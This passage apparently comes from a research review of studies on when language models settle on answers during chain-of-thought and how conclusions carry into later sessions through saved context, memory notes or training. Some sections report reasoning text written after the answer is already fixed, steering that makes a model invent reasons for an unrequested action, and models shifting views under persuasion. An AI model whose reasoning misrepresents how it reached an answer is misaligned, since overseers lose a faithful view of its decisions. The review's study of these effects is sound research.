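Other reasoning models behave differently, at least when they decide what to do. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B would call a tool, meaning an external program such as a search engine. On two sets of requests, the probe predicted the decision before the reasoning trace began, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. Its predictions before the trace and at the end matched more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could still have changed some decisions.

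At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A direction taken from an unrelated task changed none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3 normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it generated reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

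Steering usually worked better on Qwen3 with thinking on than off. The reasoning trace may have built on the initial steering, but thinking also made responses longer, which gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it uses only part of its network for each token, which they say calls for a different technique. The other study may therefore have failed to steer the model because of a limitation in its method. The tasks also differ. A model can often tell from the request and the list of tools whether any tool fits, without long reasoning.

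### Answers that form during the trace

The clearest evidence that answers form during the trace comes from arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models short sets of equations with single-digit values, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. They trained separate probes for each value at each token and layer. They kept the sums in the test problems out of the training problems so that a probe could not simply learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5.

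Before Qwen2.5 7B began its trace, the best probe identified B in 50.5% of problems and A, which takes two additions, in only 17.9%. During the trace, accuracy was close to 100% for both. Across nine models, accuracy for A before the trace ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. Each value generally became readable to the probes a few tokens before the model wrote it.

Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into a run on another, a method called activation patching. Copying activations from the trace could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but copying them from the original equations had little effect. The influential activations were mostly in the latest equation or where the text last gave a needed value. After writing "B = 5", the model seemed to get B from that text and not from an earlier internal result.

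Something similar happens when a model counts items in a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), removing the model's access to its trace when it gave the final count cut accuracy from 95% to 59%, while removing access to the items in the prompt left accuracy at 95%.

The arithmetic prompts included worked examples with a fixed format for the steps, so the models may have followed a routine they would not use on ordinary questions. Still, the equations resemble the Tesla question, with B corresponding to Tesla's age and A to the element. A model of this size might well settle on radon only after writing "86".

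### Text that continues after the answer is settled

A model can also settle on an answer partway through a trace and keep writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer and also made the model answer immediately. A separate model read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the text had reached. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the immediate answer reveals the final answer well before the text does.

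On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate from the start while the reader lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps, all the methods began near chance and improved gradually.

The performativity score is the average difference between how fast the probe and the reader improve along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference between question types was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science. Because the score compares rates of improvement, it can be near zero even if there is a constant gap between the probe and the reader.

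In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe had at least 90% confidence in one answer from start to finish. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation less than half as often per step in these traces as in the others. In one of them, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

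In another case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It initially favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same kind of gap in nine models on seven question sets. At each step, they checked whether the network gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already mentioned that answer. They estimated the probability by treating activations from inside the network as if they came from its last layer and converting them into word probabilities. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% across pairings of models and question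 sets.

In about 58% of the mismatches, the step barely changed the internal probability. Li and colleagues interpret most of this text as the model continuing to write after it has settled on an answer. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary, but it does not show that the answer came before the trace, because earlier steps may have produced it.

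The 61.9% is harder to interpret. The measure tracks the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model firmly commits to a wrong one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this by tracking the answer the model eventually gives. A threshold of 0.3 also counts a model as committed when it is evenly split between two options. Some results are hard to explain by timing alone. On one set of exam questions, agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5 7B, 19% for the 14B version and 90% for the 32B version. The measure probably also responds to something else, such as how each model phrases its answers.

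### How much difficulty explains

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that a model settles on an answer early when a question is easy for it and works out the answer in the trace otherwise. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues found that on the same recall questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate early, while the probe for a version with 1.5 billion weights started near chance.

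Jia and Mu (2026) tested this account in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They corrupted one step of a correct trace, deleted the rest and let the model continue. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

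On the exam questions, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Questions about global facts rarely need many steps, so how hard a question is for the model seems to matter more than how long the argument is.

Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty and very little to the kind of corruption. That claim seems too strong for multistep arithmetic, where changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and misleading sentences did so no more than about 24% of the time.

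They call a trace decorative when the model ignores the corrupted step, but this label can mislead. Gemma probably needs a trace to solve school mathematics problems, even though it nearly always recovered from corrupted steps in them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, solves 85% of such problems with a trace and only 9% without one. Because the original problem is still in the context, a model can redo a corrupted step, so the experiment measures dependence on that one step and not on the reasoning as a whole.

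Other results fit the account less well. On logical deduction, a reasoning trace raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 percentage points, yet probes predicted this model's answers best before the trace, with an AUC of 0.88. They did worst on Gemma 2 2B, with an AUC of 0.69, although the trace didn't improve its accuracy. If the smaller model was often guessing, no probe could have predicted its answers well.

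Li and colleagues also found that the text and the internal answer tended to agree less where a trace helped more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 pairings of models and question sets. The correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, but it still suggests that a trace can be useful even if the answer does not form in step with the text.

### What a decoded answer leaves open

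Even a very accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use in the way the researcher expects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) trained probes to detect when a model adding two numbers has to carry a one. The probes were accurate, but steering along the directions they found did not control the carry. Copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry also failed, never producing the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Dalton notes that the model may spread the carry over many places in the network, or that the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones.

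A probe may also respond to something related to the answer. On questions about anachronisms, the direction Cox and colleagues found was associated with general words such as "impossible". They conclude that it captures concepts from which the answer can be inferred, rather than a specific representation of "my answer is A". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained to detect truth may instead track whether a statement is coherent or likely. So a model does not necessarily believe an answer that researchers can decode from it.

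*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations probed at the end of a trace may contain information copied from the text, so a match between the activations and the text does not show that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it. A settled choice may also differ from a settled belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models' preferences between actions usually stabilised well before the reasoning ended, but corrections to their reported beliefs explained few of the changes in preference.

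None of these experiments tests whether a conclusion from one session affects another. Mehrafarin and Konstas come closest, because they moved activations between contexts. They copied one activation from a model's trace on a question into a separate run that asked for an immediate answer to the same question. Across 25 tasks, 17% of the copied activations produced the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen2.5 7B. Immediate answers without copying were right more often on average, at 46% and 52%.

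For each question, the researchers then averaged the activations that worked and subtracted half the average of those that did not. Turning the activation in the immediate run towards this direction raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with an ordinary trace. With this change, the models wrote about 19 tokens on average, sometimes including short intermediate steps.

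This shows that a small piece of activity can replace a long trace. But the researchers used the correct answer to decide which activations had worked. A typical trace has about 200 tokens, so some activations would succeed by luck on a yes-or-no question. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, so the researchers did not find a general way to bring out answers that the model already had. A researcher also had to move the activation by hand.

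## Studies of what later turns and sessions receive

Commercial products pass text, not activations, between contexts. What a model can use later therefore depends on which text the software keeps and whether it includes the reasoning behind a conclusion or only the conclusion.

### What developers' software keeps

According to Anthropic's page on context windows, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later models, but not for older ones. The page is undated, but it lists Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so it must be from the second half of 2026.

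Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is slightly newer, since it mentions Claude Fable 5.2. It describes recent models that can use a block of earlier reasoning only if nothing before it in the conversation has changed. The current model must also be able to read the block, and for some models the request must come from the same account. If a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, Opus receives Fable's replies but not its reasoning, which becomes available again if the developer switches back.

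OpenAI's *Conversation state*, which mentions GPT-6.2 Astra, also dates from the second half of 2026. Developers can resend encrypted reasoning with the rest of the conversation, and one setting lets models that support it use the reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, lists an alternative setting that limits the model to reasoning from the current turn. Both settings require GPT-5.6 or newer. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older guide written for GPT-5.5, the example conversation keeps the earlier questions and answers but discards the reasoning. Google encrypts Gemini's reasoning as "thought signatures". According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, undated but written for Gemini 3, developers must send these back for the model to keep its full context across turns.

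Newer models often keep their reasoning within a conversation. This does little to carry the reasoning into other conversations, especially under Anthropic's rule about unchanged text. A developer can paste Claude's answer into a new conversation, but the block of reasoning that produced it will not work there.

Software can also continue an old conversation in what looks to the user like a new session. OpenAI lets developers store conversations, including messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and reuse them across sessions and devices. It deletes individual responses after 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to stored conversations. When a conversation gets too long, Anthropic's compaction feature replaces its earlier parts with a summary, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a feature of the same name. Later turns then receive an earlier statement pairing "radon" with "86" only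 if the summary includes it.

### Radon with and without a note

In an undated guide, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers using its open gpt-oss models to remove all earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. If the model calls a tool, such as a web search, the reasoning stays until the final answer.

Suppose the model reasons that Tesla died at 86, about six months before his 87th birthday, and answers only "radon". The user objects that 1943 minus 1856 is 87. The context for the next turn contains the question, the answer and the objection, but not the reasoning about the birthday. The model may recall the exact dates from its weights again and defend radon, or it may accept the subtraction and switch to francium. If the software had kept the reasoning trace, the context would also have contained the reply to the objection.

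Agents can also save notes for later sessions, and researchers have designed several formats for them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) prompts the agent to record the key decisions in a successful task and, for each one, what happened next that shows it was necessary for success. For the Tesla question, a note might record that the agent answered "radon" and that a quiz website then accepted the answer. An agent that reads this note in a new session has good evidence that the answer is radon, but it still doesn't have Tesla's age.

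The prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) instead tells the model to extract rules that could help with similar problems, and to avoid saving exact answers and computed values. An agent following it would probably leave out radon and save a check, such as "when working out an age from two years, see whether the birthday had passed". In a later session, the agent would have to derive radon again, but with a better chance of getting it right. This would count as carry-over even though the conclusion itself was not saved.

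A later turn or session can therefore receive the sentence "the Tesla element is radon" without the reasons for it, or some of the reasons without the sentence. A note with only the sentence works as well as a full trace as long as nobody questions the answer. The two differ when new information arrives and the model has to decide how much to revise its conclusion.

### A record and a summary of the same evidence

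*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with coin tosses. Some prompts listed 64 tosses in order, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The order of the tosses gives no information about the coin, so both kinds of prompt provide the same evidence.

An observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

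$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses and $j$ heads in $m$ more, the estimated probability of heads is $(k+j+1)/(n+m+2)$. For example, 32 heads in 64 tosses give an estimate of 0.50, and 16 more tosses with only 4 heads lower it to $37/82$, or 0.45. Someone who had seen 4 heads in 8 tosses would also start at 0.50, but the same 16 tosses would lower their estimate further, to $9/26$, or 0.35, because they had much less evidence for it.

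Li and colleagues call the number of new tosses that a belief is worth its weight. To measure it, they varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence, $\pi$, and in the new evidence, $\kappa$, and fitted

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here, $a$ is the remaining influence of the old evidence and $S$ is the influence of the new evidence. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$, so $w = 64$.

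The most direct test used cases in which the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3 32B was the only model whose estimate moved about equally far, and by the right amount, after both.

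Part of the difference in movement may come from how strongly a model's answers respond to evidence in general. The weight removes this effect because it is a ratio. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that moved further after the summary, the record had a weight of 21 tosses and the summary had a weight of 22.

In other models the weights differ, and they also depend on which question is asked. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Both should lead to the same estimate. The table shows five of the nine models compared, and every figure in it should be 64.

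| Model | Next 100 tosses, record | Next 100 tosses, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The summary influences Qwen3 8B more than the record does with one question, and less with the other. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the use of summaries by always making the model more cautious or always making it less cautious.

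In the condition closest to a bare note, the prompt gave only a statement of the coin's rate and a description of the source's past accuracy. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama did not revise this rate at all after 16 new tosses. The other five models in that test gave the stated rate as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. If this applies to notes in general, the sentence "the Tesla element is radon" could be nearly impossible to overturn in one model and easy to overturn in another.

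Written reasoning removed most of the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the model received them as a record or a summary. So a summary can replace a record if it keeps the numbers that an update requires and the model actually computes with them. A summary that described the coin only as "roughly fair" would omit those numbers.

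Li and colleagues propose that, without written reasoning, a model estimates the evidence behind its answer afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a count. When they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from Llama's later computation, the record kept only about 30% of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses while the first 48 were still visible. They also used steering to create a belief that was not based on any text. In the two smallest models, 16 new tosses removed most of this belief, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. Qwen3.8 27B kept the steered belief about as well as an ordinary one, so the account may not hold for every network design.

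These experiments concern coin tosses, and Li and colleagues did not test external memory. A reasoning trace also differs from a list of tosses because one false premise can overturn its conclusion. But the comparison shows that two contexts can produce the same answer but leave the model with beliefs that behave differently.

### Text that changes a model's views

Text that carries over can also affect answers to questions that it doesn't settle. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025) asked models 51 political survey questions, such as whether they supported banning single-use plastics. The models then either read up to 80,000 words of publications on political topics and figures, or searched the web and wrote a report. The researchers then repeated the questions with all of that text still in the context.

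They also gave the models tasks in which an action implied a view, such as choosing between plastic and reusable utensils. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed.

| Model | Views, after reading | Views, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
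| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Some answers would have changed without any new text, and the table has no baseline showing how many. Random changes must be rare in GPT-5's stated views, because only 1.7% changed after research. The changes in actions are harder to interpret, because in five of the six models the figures after reading and after research are within three points of each other, as we'd expect if much of the change were random.

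Length mattered for some texts. With the two conservative works that the researchers examined at several lengths, longer reading generally led to larger shifts.

Conversation had stronger effects. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the other model used facts and evidence to persuade them, they changed 72.7% and 27.2%. These views were probably easy to change, because the researchers chose questions on which models from different companies often disagreed. The debates also resemble a long reasoning trace more than the reading task does, because the context filled up with arguments the model had written itself.

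New views that a model reaches in its chain-of-thought would not carry over to an isolated session. The practical risk comes from software that passes the text containing those views to later sessions. A user could then notice that the model's position on a moral question has drifted over several sessions and not know why.

It is also unclear how many of the changes were mistakes. Someone who reads 80,000 words of political argument may reasonably change their mind. To separate good revisions from bad ones, researchers need questions where the evidence determines what a model should believe.

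### When a belief should change

Xu, Xu and colleagues built such a test in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (May 2026). The model receives a list of hypotheses and then a series of clues. After each clue, it has to name exactly the hypotheses that are still possible. In one version the hypotheses are rules about three numbers, and in the other they are faults in an electrical circuit. A program works out the right answer at every step.

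For example, suppose the only possible rules are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10". The model first gets the clue that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule. The sum is 12, which rules out the second possibility and leaves the first. If a later message corrects the clue to "3, 8, 1 follows the rule", the model has to drop the first possibility and restore the second.

The test includes three kinds of conversation. In the first, new clues are redundant, so the answer should stay the same. In the second, a correction replaces an earlier clue, so the answer should change. In the third, the clues come with irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, which the model should ignore. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5 9B before and after Xu and colleagues trained it with rewards for naming the right set of hypotheses.

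| What the model should do | Rules, before | Rules, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its answer | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 12.1% |
| Revise its answer | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 15.9% |
| Ignore irrelevant text | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 16.3% |

These rates overstate how often the model fails on a single attempt. Xu and colleagues ran each conversation three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a failure rate of 47.0% would correspond to about 19% per run, and 95.4% to about 64%. The figures for keeping an answer also seem to include cases where the model didn't start with the right answer.

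Still, some patterns suggest a real difficulty with managing beliefs. The untrained model failed more often when a correction came long after the faulty clue. When asked to rank the hypotheses, it sometimes put a correct one first but left it out of its answer. Training greatly reduced failures involving irrelevant text, even though the training examples contained none, which suggests the model learned something more general than the task's format. Larger models also make these errors. In a pilot test with irrelevant text, three leading models from the time had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

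*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. It used questions on which any option could be correct, so that ability would not affect the result. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, every clue was still in the context when the model received the correction. If a model instead had only a saved note reading "the numbers ascend" and was told that the clue about 3, 8, 1 was wrong, the note wouldn't show whether the conclusion had depended on that clue.

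### Beliefs in an outside store

Before chatbots had memory features, some researchers tried to store a model's beliefs, and the links between them, outside the network. BeliefBank (2021) used a constraint solver to find and repair contradictions among a model's answers, but people had to write the rules linking those answers. In *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the model generated the rules itself.

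Their system starts from a possible answer and asks the model for statements that would support it. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements really imply the answer, and repeats the process for the supporting statements. The result is a graph, typically with more than 350 elements per question, in which every statement and rule has a confidence score. Rejecting the model's verdict on a statement has a cost equal to the confidence in it, and so does breaking a rule. The solver looks for the set of verdicts with the lowest total cost,

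$$\sum_s \text{cost}_s + \sum_r \text{cost}_r.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers yes to "Tesla died at 86" and "element 86 is radon", each with confidence 0.9, but no to "the Tesla element is radon", with confidence 0.6. It also assigns confidence 0.8 to the rule that the first two statements imply the third. Keeping all three answers breaks this rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Changing either of the first two answers to no has a penalty of 0.9. Changing the third answer to yes has the lowest penalty, 0.6.

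With different numbers, the solver could change a yes to a no, which reasoning cannot do in Dietrich and colleagues' formal model. Kassner and colleagues report that their method raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. The model's weights stay frozen, so it would still answer no if asked about the Tesla element without the rest of the system. Kassner and colleagues attribute the repaired beliefs to the larger system. Whether such a store could be part of a believer's mind is a separate philosophical question.

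### When a saved conclusion is wrong

Many recent agents keep their memories as ordinary text that a model writes and later rewrites, with no solver to check it. Suppose such an agent subtracts the years, concludes that the Tesla element is francium, and saves only that conclusion. In the next session it reads the note, answers "francium", and saves a second note recording that it gave that answer. Both notes come from the same bad subtraction, though they seem to support each other. Deleting the first note would leave the second in place.

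*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent infers a faulty rule from its experience, the rule shapes its later attempts, and a model that summarises those attempts writes the rule into memory again. According to the paper, errors don't inevitably grow in this way.

An error can survive even if the agent never uses it, because a model copies it while updating the memory. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias. The researchers measure how many valid facts survive as well as how many errors do, so a method can't score well by erasing everything. They also trained the model that writes the memory to depend less on corrupted parts of the old memory. Their review of earlier work mentions that software that compares notes by similarity of meaning can miss contradictions. Such software would rate "the Tesla element is radon" and "the Tesla element is francium"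 as near-duplicates.

Saving the reasoning along with the conclusion would make the mistake easier to find. If the note read "francium, because 1943 minus 1856 is 87", a model with the exact dates could identify the error. But the reasoning can also be wrong, and a model may be more likely to accept a false conclusion when a detailed argument accompanies it. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, leaving failed approaches in the context was enough to do harm.

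The software also has to track which conclusions depend on which grounds, and this tracking can be crude. Anthropic advises developers who remove secrets or injected text from a conversation to delete every block of reasoning that comes after the text first appears, whether or not the reasoning used it. The advice covers only the reasoning, so a conclusion that Claude drew from the injected text and stated in a reply could remain.

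Keeping records of the original episodes may be safer than having a model condense them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents could benefit from records of individual past episodes but did not reliably turn them into lasting general lessons. Some agents could choose whether to keep, delete or combine their records while solving a series of puzzles. They kept the original episodes by default and did better than agents that had to combine theirs. An agent that kept the whole francium conversation would still have the wrong answer in its memory, but also the subtraction.

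## Experiments that train conclusions into the weights

Without a saved note, a conclusion can affect later sessions only through the weights, and in practice changing them nearly always means further training.

To train a model on a piece of text, software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that text. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the text more likely:

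$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{text}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Every later session starts from the updated weights $\theta'$, so training on "the Tesla element is radon" makes that sentence more likely in all of them. The model may still fail when someone rewords the question or asks whether the Tesla element is a gas.

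Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, proposed tests for whether training has changed a model's belief consistently. If training gets a model to accept "A viper is a vertebrate", the model should also accept the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence "A viper has a brain". Its answers about whether vipers are venomous, or whether Chile is a country, should stay the same. The models they tested were very small by today's standards, and methods for updating them worked much less well when several updates were made in a row. The tests are still a good way to judge newer work.

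### Traces that earn a reward

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training in which a model's own reasoning traces affect its weights. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and the software then makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a common version, the weight given to response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually rescaled:

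$$A_i \propto r_i - \bar{r}.$$

Suppose a model writes five traces about the Tesla question, and three reach radon (reward 1) and two reach francium (reward 0). The average reward is 0.6, so each radon trace gets a coefficient proportional to 0.4 and each francium trace gets one proportional to −0.6. If the model wrote the same radon trace for a customer the next day, no program would score it or update the weights, so it would not affect later sessions.

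The update applies to everything the model wrote, including the reasoning. If the model reasons before it answers, training mainly teaches it to write reasoning that ends in radon. The model then re-derives the conclusion more reliably, but the answer it gives without reasoning may not change.

Developers can also reward direct answers, as Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used factual questions and told the models not to reason first. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into a search engine, and from 64% to 70% on TriviaQA. The researchers had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the model could not have learned these answers during this training.

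They also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, but only 6% to 13% of those where none were. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the answers that training brought out, so training mostly changed which of its existing candidate answers came first. Training barely helped on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training on one set of facts improved recall of others that the model previously couldn't produce.

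A model can score better with thinking switched off without getting better at answering directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking switched off. The 8B model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but it had largely gone back to reasoning in its visible answer. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, with ten times as many phrases such as "wait". When the researchers took the small part of its internal activity that distinguishes thinking from non-thinking mode and reset it to what it would have been in the original model, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

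### Deductive Closure Training

A more direct approach is to train a model on conclusions it has drawn from a statement. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that training leads a model to assign high probability to the statements in its training text, but not necessarily to their consequences. For example, a model that can't give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may answer correctly if the prompt includes the years of his birth and death.

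They call a model coherent if all the statements to which it gives high probability are logically compatible. They call it complete if, whenever it gives high probability to $P$ and $P$ implies $Q$, it also gives high probability to $Q$. Completeness corresponds to what Dietrich and colleagues call closedness. A model with both properties is closed under logical deduction.

The method has five steps:

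1. Take a seed statement, which may come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it. An optional check discards any that don't really stand in that relation to the seed.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed.
4. Choose the most probable way of labelling all the statements true or false, while ruling out any labelling in which the seed is true but one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true.
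5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

If $t_j$ is the label of statement $r_j$, and $c(T)$ is 1 for a permitted labelling $T$ and 0 otherwise, the fourth step selects

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j).$$

In an example with invented numbers, the seed is "the Tesla element is francium", which the model rates 0.6 likely to be true. The model writes one implication, "Tesla died at 87", which it rates 0.1, and one contradiction, "Tesla died at 86", which it rates 0.9. Accepting the seed means accepting the implication and rejecting the contradiction, which scores $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.006$. Rejecting the seed doesn't constrain the other two labels, and the best labelling then scores $0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.324$. The method therefore rejects francium and trains the model on "Tesla died at 86". It would train the model on "radon" only if the model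 had also written that as a contradiction.

If the seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its label as true and discards whatever conflicts with it.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own output under certain conditions, for a simplified version that skips the fourth step. Let $p^*$ be a lower bound on the chance that the seed is correct, and let $q$ be the average chance of answering a new question correctly when a correct seed is in the context. The trained model then answers correctly with probability at least $p^*q$, which is an improvement if it exceeds the original probability. For example, if seeds are correct 80% of the time and a correct seed raises the chance of answering "radon" from 0.60 to 0.98, the trained model's chance is at least $0.8 \times 0.98 = 0.784$. If only half the seeds are correct, the bound is 0.49, which does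 not guarantee an improvement.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. The first row of the table compares it with prompting alone, and the other rows compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Comparison | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims true or false (CREAK), with seeds from the model | 71.7 | 83.5 |
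| Multi-step consequences of 10 new facts (MQUAKE) | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Multi-step consequences of 1,000 new facts (MQUAKE) | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Naming the child after training on "the child's mother is..." | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Completing a person's description in reverse | 3.0 | 15.7 |

MQUAKE requires a model to use a new fact, not just repeat it. For instance, a model that learns the UK has a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. Ordinary fine-tuning almost never achieved this. The last two rows come from a test of the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B.

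Deduction contributes less to the gain on CREAK than the method's name suggests. Training only on seeds that the model rated likely, with no implications or contradictions, reached 80.0%, and the difference from 83.5% is within the experiment's uncertainty. The reversal results also need some care because the model writes implications of each fact before training, so some of the training text may have contained the reversed sentence itself.

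This suggests a general limit of the method, which trains the model only on consequences that have been written out. The experiments wrote out only one layer of them. Training leaves consequences that the model never writes down mostly unaffected, except where the network generalizes.

### Training on self-written notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built on this by teaching a model to write better training text. Their system, SEAL, gives Qwen2.5 7B a passage and asks it for implications. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on each set of implications, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. SEAL then trains the original model to write implications like those that produced the copies that answered best.

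The base model answered 32.7% of these questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone raised accuracy to only 33.5%, adding implications written by the base model raised it to 39.7%, and SEAL raised it to 47.0%. The questions were new to the model but concerned the content of the passage, so they test rewordings and fairly close consequences, not distant ones. Later work such as *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses SEAL's prompt and trains on up to 30 self-written implications per passage.

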